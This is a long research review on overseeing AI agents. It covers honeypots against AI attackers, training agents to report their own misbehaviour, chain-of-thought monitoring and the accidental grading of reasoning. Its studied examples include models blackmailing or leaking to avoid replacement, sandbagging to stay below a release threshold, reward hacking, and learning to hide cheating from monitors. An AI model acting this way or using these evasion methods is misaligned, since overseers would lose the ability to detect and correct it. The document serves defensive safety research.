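| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Decoys clearly slowed the testers down, and those who also received a warning generally made the least progress. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some testers in that group blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist.

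The warning mostly sent testers looking for the deception instead of helping them avoid the decoys. Warned testers first touched a decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, and set off about 60% more decoy alerts. Fewer warned testers tried to log in to a decoy (11, compared with 22 unwarned ones), but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to the warned testers' slower progress and saw no evidence that the warning led them to avoid logging in to decoys. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and this person, who reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," also mistook several real machines for fakes.

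Every tester on a network with decoys triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. A single packet was enough to trigger an alert, and a scan of the whole network would reach all 50 decoys, which makes this result less surprising. The testers also faced no real consequences for getting caught, and over half said that a typical job takes a week or more. The researchers left nonsignificant comparisons out of the paper for lack of space, so the reported effects may look more consistent than the full results would.

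### What a known decoy is still worth

The Tularosa testers knew that there might be decoys but not how to recognize them, and this vague warning made them waste effort. The Rouxii agents were accurate because they had received detailed clues for the exact products they faced.

Even agents that identify decoys accurately usually have to probe a machine first. Inside a company's network, that contact can be enough to raise the alarm. Suppose the network has 50 decoys and 50 real machines, five of which are vulnerable. An attacker who tries machines in random order has a 5/55, or 9%, chance of reaching a vulnerable one before touching a decoy. Recognizing a decoy after touching it doesn't help the attacker if someone responds to the alarm in time. The protection disappears if the attacker can identify decoys beforehand, for example from a stolen list of the company's machines.

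On the public internet, contact with a honeypot means very little because scripts constantly scan everything. A honeypot there has to keep the agent's attention long enough to learn something, as does a trap that needs several samples of the agent's writing. If an agent recognizes the trap, this therefore harms honeypots that gather information about attackers much more than it harms simple alarms inside a private network.

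Knowing that decoys are present may also deter agents from attacking real machines. Cordeiro and colleagues asked their agents what they would do next, then asked again after telling them that honeypots were present. Agents without clues decided to avoid 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, and agents with clues decided to avoid 40%. These targets included both real services and decoys. But agents with clues rarely mistake a real server for a decoy, so they can also use their suspicions to save effort. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could allocate a limited budget effectively by using a honeypot detector to decide which machines to skip. Defenders could try to make real machines look more like decoys, though they can't copy signs such as accepting any password.

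Agents that don't recognize a decoy can waste a lot of time on it. In the Rouxii tests, an older attack system called PentestGPT failed to reach a proper verdict on 626 of 1,008 honeypots, and with one model it averaged nearly two and a half hours per run. Rouxii took about five minutes without the clues. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (2026) describes decoys designed to cause such delays with false leads and tedious recovery tasks. In tests on seven models, these decoys cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold, according to *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026). The 91% figure is the best case, and Tracebit has a commercial interest in the results because it sells decoys. Still, a delay is especially valuable alongside an alarm, because it gives staff more time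 to respond before the agent reaches a real target.

Defenders can also add a decoy tool to their own agent's list of tools. No legitimate task needs the decoy, so a call to it suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, added such decoys to an open-source detector, but had so far tested only that the code worked, not how many attacks the decoys catch.

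## Agents trained to report their own misbehavior

A decoy tool raises an alarm when a hijacked agent calls it by mistake. A developer can also give an agent a tool openly meant for reporting its own misbehavior, and train the agent to use the tool whenever it breaks the rules.

The training matters because agents rarely report themselves without it. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four openly available models tools for alerting an AI or human monitor, then tempted them to misbehave, for example with leaked answers to math problems. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that warranted it, according to a separate judge model. Rewarding them for using the tools produced more reports than there were cases, but the extra reports concerned minor faults. No model reported a high-severity case. The models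 also favored whichever monitor seemed most lenient. When they could choose between an AI and three ranks of human reviewer, they almost never chose the most senior.

### Self-incrimination training

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, call their method self-incrimination. It has three steps:

1. An agent works in 45 synthetic environments, with instructions to pursue a hidden side task while it completes a user's main task. After filtering, this yields about 400 pairs of contrasting trajectories (records of everything the agent did) for each model.
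2. A labeler that can see the full instructions identifies every action that serves the side task. The researchers insert a call to a tool named "report_scheming" alongside each one.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the edited trajectories.

The agent learns to carry out the hidden task and report it at the same time. Lee and colleagues then tested three models in 15 unfamiliar environments, where the agents wrote software, ran computer systems or did office work. The typical test run had 39 to 51 tool calls, about twice as many as in training.

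Their main measure is the rate of undetected successful attacks:

P(attack succeeds) × P(attack goes undetected, given that it succeeds).

If an agent completes its hidden task in 50% of runs and reports 80% of those, it completes the task without reporting it in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of runs. A barrier reduces this rate by making the agent less likely to complete the task, and a tripwire reduces it by making the agent more likely to report that it did.

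| Model | Before training | After training | Implied share of successful attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the agents succeeded as often after training as before. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 mini still left two in five successful attacks unreported.

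False reports on harmless runs were close to zero. Lee and colleagues let their strongest outside monitor, an untrained copy of GPT-4.1, flag 5% of harmless runs, and it still missed more attacks. The difference in false alarms may matter more than the difference in recall. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack and a monitor flags 5% of harmless runs, only about 2% of its alarms are correct, even if it catches every attack. If an agent reports 89% of attacks and files a false report in one harmless run in 1,000, about 47% of its reports would be correct. However, a rate "close to zero" in an experiment could be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and when attacks are this rare, the share of correct reports depends heavily on which it is.

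### Reporting compared with ignoring

Lee and colleagues also used the same data to train barriers. One version of GPT-4.1 learned to refuse when it noticed conflicting hidden instructions. Another learned to complete the main task and ignore the hidden one. Both had fewer undetected successful attacks than the original model, because they attacked less often.

The version that learned to ignore hidden tasks complied with only 4% of harmless system instructions, down from 97%, because it had learned to ignore any system instruction that looked like a side task. For example, a company might use the system prompt to ask an agent to keep a list of complaints while it handles customers' requests.

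Training the model to report avoided this problem. On seven tests of general ability, the reporting model also stayed closer to the original than the models trained by any other method, which makes sense given the training examples. An example of ignoring a hidden task changes what the agent does throughout the run, whereas an example of reporting only adds a few tool calls. The reporting model therefore still carried out hidden tasks when instructed to.

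The fall to 4% is evidence against one way of training a barrier with a few hundred examples. Adding harmless side tasks that the agent should complete might have helped, as harmless examples did for Karne's guard model.

The measure also gives equal credit to an attack that never happened and an attack that succeeded but was reported. That is reasonable for a hidden flaw in new software, which someone can remove before release. It is much less reasonable for a deleted database, unless the report arrives in time for software to pause the deletion. Without such a pause, the agent trained to ignore the instruction is the safer choice to manage the database.

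### Misbehavior that nobody requested

In the main tests, the agent misbehaved because it was instructed to. Developers worry more about an agent that decides to misbehave by itself. Lee and colleagues tested this with an agent that managed a company's email and had the goal of serving American interests. The agent discovered that an executive was pushing to replace it and could stop him by using blackmail, leaking confidential information or canceling an emergency rescue, none of which it was told to do.

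Training agents to report instructed misbehavior carried over to scenarios with no hidden instructions. In one run, the agent forwarded confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool. Undetected attacks became rarer as the number of training pairs rose from 42 to 131 and then to 395. Models trained to refuse or ignore hidden instructions improved much less, presumably because these scenarios had none. Providing the tool without the training sometimes made agents behave worse. The researchers suspect that mentioning "scheming" in the tool description introduced the idea.

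This result matters most for the method's practical value, but the scenarios are contrived. They give the agent an obvious conflict and victim and a short list of dramatic options, so the model should easily recognize its misbehavior. An agent that gradually cuts corners over a week of work may never reach a point that resembles the training examples.

### Attacks that outside monitors miss

Self-reports and outside monitors catch different attacks. When set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that agents reported. Some attacks would have escaped it even if it had flagged half of all harmless runs. These were often attacks in which each action looks normal, such as booking an unnecessarily expensive flight or adding a hidden flaw to ordinary code. An outside monitor has to infer the agent's purpose from its actions, while the agent has already processed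 the instruction or conflict that led to them. The monitor did at least as well as self-reports at catching malware downloads, which look suspicious to anyone.

Adding self-reports to a monitor may be more useful than adding a second monitor of the same kind, which would probably share many of the first one's blind spots. When the researchers optimized prompts against each defense with full knowledge of how it worked, no single defense withstood the attacks, and the combination of self-reports and a monitor worked best.

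### Other ways to train a report

Three related methods differ from self-incrimination in when the report comes and what the training rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate report that the model writes after its answer. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan question a model after it finishes a task. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (2025), Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues train a model to emit a warning marker while it writes something harmful.

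| Method | When the report comes | What training rewards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-incrimination | Alongside each forbidden action | Calling the reporting tool | Attacks succeed unreported in 6% to 14% of runs |
| Confessions | After the answer, on request | Honesty in the report, however bad the answer | The model breaks instructions and doesn't confess in 4.4% of tests |
| Self-report fine-tuning | After the task, under questioning | Admitting its own factual errors | Detection score rises from 0 to 0.98 |
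| Red flag token | During harmful output | Predicting the marker in harmful text while changing little else | Near-perfect defense against two realistic attacks on small models |

#### Confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report on its own answer, listing the instructions the answer should have satisfied, whether it satisfied each one, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate model scores this report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and receive another for admitting it.

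In one test, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even where the count was wrong, which fooled a weak judge, but it admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. During training against this judge, wrong counts got past the judge more and more often. The model's confessions became more honest over the same period, although the same judge scored them, and it eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

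The 4.4% figure, like the measure Lee and colleagues use, is the chance that the model both misbehaves and fails to confess, not the share of violations that go unconfessed. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half the tests, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The tests were meant to provoke misbehavior, so 8.8% is probably closer to the truth. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

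#### Self-report fine-tuning

Li and colleagues started with a much simpler task. They wrote 385 factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. They then trained the model to reply honestly when asked in a follow-up question whether the answer was true. None of these 770 examples contained hidden goals, tools or instructions to keep secrets.

They then gave GPT-4.1 hidden objectives in four longer tasks and ordered it to keep the objectives confidential. One agent had to book only American Airlines flights despite much higher prices, and another had to share a user's location with an outsider. When questioned, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and made false admissions in at most 1% of harmless runs. The detection score is F1, or 2PR / (P + R), where *P* is precision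 and *R* is recall, so a score of 0.98 requires both to be high. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model and none from the original. The training didn't make the agents any less likely to pursue their hidden objectives.

The honesty transferred only when the model had learned to make the mistakes as well as admit them. When the researchers trained it only to admit errors already present in the conversation, questioning recovered no details on any of the four tasks. The method therefore requires deliberately training a model to give false answers. This training also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request, which it did 61% of the time, down from 72%. The secrecy order was also a system instruction, so some of the new honesty may just be disobedience. Li and colleagues doubt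 that this is the main explanation, but they acknowledge that their tests can't separate the two.

One way to avoid such side effects is to keep the honest reporter separate from the working model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior. Li and colleagues tried something similar by having the fine-tuned model answer questions about runs by an unmodified GPT-4.1. Detection fell slightly, and recovery of details fell more. The reporter was also vulnerable to an innocent cover story, which the fine-tuned agent had resisted on three of the four tasks.

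#### The red flag token

A red flag token is a special marker added to the model's vocabulary, which the provider's software removes before the user sees the text. Xhonneux and colleagues inserted it at random points in harmful answers and trained three small open models to minimize

8 × (change on harmless conversations) + (change after the marker) + 3 × (failure to predict the marker in harmful text).

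The first two terms keep the model's other predictions close to the original. The marker doesn't have to appear in the output, because the provider can read its probability at each step and raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. The threshold was 0.1% for two of the models and 1% for the third.

Refusal alarms miss the requests that a model answers. This method addresses that gap because its marker responds to the answer itself. The method almost always produced a refusal or a flag when attackers wrote the opening of the model's answer or asked the same question up to 16 times, but these results don't measure the marker alone. When the researchers disabled the models' ability to refuse by altering their internal activity, the marker still worked on one model but failed on the other two. An attacker who can alter a model in this way already has it on a private computer, where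 a flag would alert nobody.

### Would a deceptive model stop reporting?

A serious objection to all four methods is that a model that wants to conceal something has a reason to get rid of the report, and concealment already happens. OpenAI said in September 2026 that some of its systems had concealed information, coordinated or bypassed restrictions during testing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026).

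Lee and colleagues reply that they don't need to change the model's goals. Language models have a strong tendency to continue familiar patterns, which is one reason jailbreaks are hard to prevent. If training makes a report the natural continuation of covert misbehavior, it should be hard for the model to misbehave without reporting it. They think such a habit is "likely easier to robustly instill than alignment".

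The evidence gives this reply some support. A few hundred examples were enough to establish the habit of reporting, and it appeared in scenarios where the agent had chosen to misbehave. Li and colleagues' model admitted its objectives despite direct orders to keep them secret. Golchin and Wetter argue that models lack the willingness to report, whereas training them to use a reporting tool improves their ability. But the tool can still work as an alarm if the agent is unwilling, as long as the agent calls it.

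However, jailbreaks can get around refusal, which is also a trained habit. A trained habit of reporting misbehavior could have the same kind of gaps, and a capable agent might find them without an attacker's help.

A model normally can't edit its own weights, so it can't unlearn the habit of reporting itself just by wanting to. Further training can remove the habit, so whether it lasts depends heavily on what the developer rewards afterwards. Suppose a developer trains an agent to report itself and then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, ending every run in which the agent files a report. Runs with a report now earn less, so training will tend to remove the reports and may leave the misbehavior in place, even if the agent never intends to deceive anyone. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned finished models and then tested them, so their results don't show how long the habit would last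 under such training.

Confessions are meant to avoid the problem by rewarding the report separately. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might win even with an imperfect judge. Let *v* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. If the reward depends only on whether the judge accepts the report, honesty earns more when

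v > d.

A model that cheated on a programming task can show exactly how it did so, which makes *v* high. To deny cheating, it needs a story that holds up, so *d* should be lower. Confessing is also easier than solving the original problem, so Barak and colleagues expect the model to cheat on the task and then admit it.

The argument works best for misbehavior that is easy to check once someone points it out, like a wrong word count. If an agent tampers with a measurement so subtly that the judge accepts a denial 99.9% of the time but understands a complicated honest explanation only 95% of the time, the agent earns more reward by denying it. A stronger judge or a large penalty for omissions would help, but the agent still earns more by staying silent where the judge is weakest, which is where the developer most needs a report.

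One result already looks a little like this. Barak and colleagues compared confessions on several tests before and after training, and confessions improved on most of them. They got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model is told that scoring above 50% will prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. The researchers consider these borderline cases. Still, wrong answers are common and harmless, and admitting the motive would have made the report alarming.

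### Older models and instructed misbehavior

The experiments show that training can make models report their own misbehavior with little downside, and that the reporting can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. But the models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far less capable than current models, so the experiments can't show that the training would work on a model able to reason about its reporting habit and plan around it.

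Relying on tests in which the model misbehaves on request is also risky. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on models that had learned to lie through training. The three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on the instructed models but only 50% to 65% on the trained ones, where guessing would score 50%. Self-reports may hold up better than these outside detectors. But Li and colleagues also gave their models every hidden objective in the prompt, and they warn that their results might not apply to objectives acquired in training. A model could even pursue such an objective without being able to describe it, and then it couldn't report the objective even if it were honest.

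Newer models more often volunteer that a task has a problem. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 versions of AI models on tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions, so that an agent could cheat to pass. Among agents that didn't cheat, the share whose final report mentioned the conflict rose from 55% in versions released before July 2026 to 87% in later ones. Claude Opus 5 mentioned it in all 60 of its reports. But after correcting for mentions that a keyword search had missed, the study estimates that only about 51% of agents that cheated mentioned the conflict, compared with 83% of those that didn't.

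Agents therefore disclose voluntarily least often when disclosure would be most useful, but a developer can still learn something from their silence. If 10% of agents cheat, about 24% of those that don't mention the conflict are cheaters. That is too low to conclude that a silent agent cheated, but high enough to justify checking its work. The figure will rise if honest agents start mentioning such conflicts almost every time and cheaters mention them no more often than they do now.

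## Keeping chain of thought out of the training reward

Leading models usually write a *chain of thought*, reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Developers can read it, and an agent that doesn't mention cheating in its final report may have described it plainly there. This gives developers an alarm that they didn't have to train into the model. When they find bad reasoning, they can penalize it in training, as they would a bad answer, or leave it unpenalized and keep monitoring the chain of thought.

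OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why this reasoning should be revealing. Reinforcement learning normally rewards only the final result, so writing down a bad intention doesn't lower the model's reward. It also favors reasoning that helps the model succeed, so the text tends to contain reasoning the model actually uses. Both reasons weaken once a grader scores the reasoning, because training then also rewards text that the grader scores highly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safeguards, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

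### What a penalty teaches

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported what happened when they penalized a model in training for thinking about *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading, such as by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. The reward depended on the model's reasoning as well as its results. According to the passage quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, this could improve performance in the short run, but some misbehavior continued and the model could learn to hide its intent. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of the most capable models, and OpenAI made it a policy not to grade reasoning directly in training.

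The penalty can backfire. Suppose a model passes a task 60% of the time when it works honestly and every time when it cheats. It earns 1 point for a pass and loses 1 point whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. The monitor flags 95% of runs in which the model writes about cheating and 5% of all other runs. On average, open cheating earns 0.05 points, honest work 0.55 and silent cheating 0.95. The penalty discourages open cheating, but the best policy is to cheat without mentioning it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it lowers the rewards for honest work and silent cheating by the same amount.

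Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to an excerpt from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, and the number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have thought that cheating had fallen by about a tenth. In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the grading probably made the model mention them less often.

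### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behavior, such as whether the model cheated. It depends on both the model and the monitor. OpenAI measures it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add a hint to a task and test whether the monitor can detect from the model's reasoning that the hint changed its answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result.

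The score, which *Monitoring Monitorability* calls g-mean², is

recall × (1 − false positive rate).

A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so most alarms can be false even when the score is high.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also helped monitors. Most of that benefit came from the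 reasoning the model wrote before replying, since the replies revealed less.

A monitorability score can fall even when a model hasn't started hiding things. On a test of sandbagging, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. By then the model was rarely sandbagging, so the monitor was mostly looking for explanations of chance errors. Their revised method reports no score when the behavior is too rare to measure.

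Guan and colleagues also distinguish monitorability from *faithfulness*, which requires the chain of thought to reflect everything the model computed. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the work. To catch misbehavior, the monitor needs only enough of the reasoning to expose it.

### Can models control what they write?

Even without a grader, a model might hide its reasoning if it knew that someone was reading. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested whether 13 models could do so on request. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain relevant words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote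 in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

Models complied slightly more when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models also complied somewhat more, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance. In one small open model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Still, avoiding a word on request is only a proxy for concealing a plan. A model with a reason to hide something may be better or worse at it than these figures suggest.

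OpenAI called the test a canary because rising scores would give early warning that models were learning to shape their reasoning, and the warning came within months. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, according to Cheng, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

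Keeping graders away from the reasoning can stop training from teaching models to censor themselves, but it can't stop them from writing less reasoning if they no longer need to. The November study found that some changes in architecture, and better text prediction before fine-tuning, let models solve more problems without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better prediction consistently has this effect. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra already does less of its reasoning in visible text.

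### The accidental grading of 2026

The policy is also easy to break by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a new automated system had found some past training runs in which graders had access to the model's reasoning. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability but doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

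OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft, and Redwood published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It describes two main pieces of evidence: graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood concluded that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models.

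The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too rare for these tests. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. Redwood also describes a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of its reasoning and a grader that marks it down only in those cases. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs, so this would involve about 15 runs in a million. (The review gives ten times that figure, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning its wish for power while the monitorability score stayed the same.

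Redwood suggests that the whole training process may have involved ten trillion tokens, so even a share of fifteen in a million would be about 150 million tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or greater amounts of grading did not change several properties of the reasoning. However, those properties did not include rare admissions of bad goals, which might disappear faster. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading had suppressed such admissions or other worrying statements.

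In this scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But the developer would lose the earlier warning that the model has bad goals, and later models trained on its output might inherit the problem. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, partly because the amount of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret. Redwood said the evidence would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

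Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic relied little on its models' reasoning in its safety claims, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. The essay also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI's scan later found that it had made the same mistake.

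The larger error should have been easy to find. If someone had checked what the grader received in 100 random episodes, they would have had a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92^100) of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought. The same check has only a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of episodes. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes, an automated test that could cover far more episodes.

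For Anthropic's models, accidental grading of the reasoning may not be the main problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that these models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers. Training that makes answers look good can then make the reasoning look good too, even if no grader sees the reasoning.

### Selecting a model and training one

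A developer can also use an alarm to decide which model to release without making it part of the reward. Suppose half the candidate models are bad, and a check passes every good model and 10% of the bad ones. Of 100 candidates, 50 good ones and five bad ones pass, so 5/55, or about 9%, of those that pass are bad. If the developer keeps training fresh candidates and releases the first to pass, the risk is still 9%, however many fail first. More attempts raise the chance that some candidate passes, but not the chance that any given bad one does.

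Training on the check can do exactly that. If it raises the pass rate of bad models from 10% to 60%, then 30 bad models pass along with the 50 good ones, and 37.5% of those that pass are bad. The general formula, where *b* is the share of candidates that are bad, *m* is the pass rate of bad models and *g* that of good ones, is

share of passing models that are bad = bm / (bm + (1 − b)g).

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers to translate a phrase, and stops at the first who can, will probably find one. But a poster offering a million pounds for saying a given French sentence will attract any passer-by, because anyone can look up the translation.

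How well selection works depends on how many of the candidates are good and how accurate the check is. If 90% of candidates are bad and the check judges both good and bad candidates correctly 90% of the time, half of those that pass are still bad. The post concedes that if only 1% of candidates are good, and a good one is just twice as likely to pass as a bad one, selection raises the chance of getting a good model to only about 2%.

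### When repeated retraining wears out the check

The cycle of audits and retraining in *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, lies between selecting and training. Bowman acknowledges that each round puts a little selection pressure on the checks, so a model that passes may have evaded them. He thinks developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening the checks if they had excellent versions of all the ones the essay lists, but a handful of rounds might be too many with only two or three checks and some bad luck.

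The 9% figure is too optimistic for this process even if nobody trains on the checks, because it assumes that the developer knows half the candidates are good. Suppose instead that the training method is equally likely to produce good models half the time or never. With the same check, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 23% chance of being bad. That chance rises to 63% if the first pass comes on the fourth attempt, and to 99% if it comes on the tenth, because nine failures are strong evidence that the method doesn't work. Bowman's plan partly allows for this by having developers change course if they keep failing in consistent ways.

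A good diagnosis makes the next candidate more likely to be good. If the developer finds that a badly designed task rewarded cheating and repairs it, *b* falls and the check works as before. If the developer tries changes until the warning disappears, without knowing why, some of those changes may only make bad models harder to detect, which raises *m*.

It also matters how much information about the check reaches training. If each round gives only one pass or fail for the whole model, 20 rounds can distinguish at most about a million variants of the training. Reinforcement learning with the check in the reward scores each of many episodes separately and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Retraining becomes more like this when developers study flagged transcripts and write training examples to match them. Once they train on the flagged cases themselves, or copy the check into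 a grader, they are training on the signal, even if they still call it an audit.

Bowman's remedy is to introduce new checks late in the process. Suppose retraining has raised the pass rate of bad models to 60%, and the developer then adds a new check that passes all good models and 10% of bad ones. If the new check's errors are independent of the old one's, adding it lowers the share of bad models among those that pass from 37.5% to about 6%. But a model that has learned to hide from one check may also be better at hiding from others. Developers could measure this by training a deliberately flawed model against one detector and testing how much worse the others become at catching it. If a model fails the new check and the developer retrains to fix that, the new check becomes part of the training loop, as the old one did.

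### Arguments for training on the signal

Refusing to train on the best evidence of cheating has an obvious drawback, since a model rewarded for cheating will keep learning to cheat. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research argues that researchers can develop ways to remove misalignment by iterating, or even training, against detectors, and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that ordinary training already rewards many things related to good behavior. On this view, developers should use some signals in training and hold others in reserve.

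The main reply is that a developer who trains on a detector and sees fewer alarms can't tell whether the misbehavior has stopped or the detector has stopped catching it. Google's researchers could tell only because they could also recognize hacks from the solutions themselves. Experiments with training on the reasoning are reasonable when the developer has a separate check like this, at least on models that nobody will release. But the reasoning is most valuable for catching misbehavior that leaves no visible trace in the result, and in those cases the developer would have no such check. The reasoning is therefore a strong candidate for the reserve of signals kept out of training.

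A more promising approach rewards reasoning for being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning helps predict its output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad thoughts. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained against a monitor, so some of the damage from earlier grading may be reversible. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. But reasoning can predict an action without revealing its purpose. A model that plans to add a security flaw could describe the exact change to the code and call it a routine simplification.

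Developers can also act on what they read in the chain of thought without scoring it. If the reasoning shows that a model is passing programming tasks by tampering with the tests, engineers can repair the tests so that tampering no longer earns a reward. When Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it adjusted the fine-tuning, which partially reduced the problem. In the earlier example, repairing the tests would cut the reward for silent cheating from 0.95 to below zero, while honest work would still earn 0.55. Training would then discourage cheating without adding an incentive to hide it, but developers would have to find and repair each flaw separately.

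## Decoy tasks that test whether a model breaks rules

Engineers can deliberately build flawed programming tests to find out whether a model would cheat. In these decoy tasks, the model either cannot succeed honestly or has a forbidden shortcut available. If it takes the shortcut, its training to follow the rules has failed, and the developer finds out before anyone gets hurt.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

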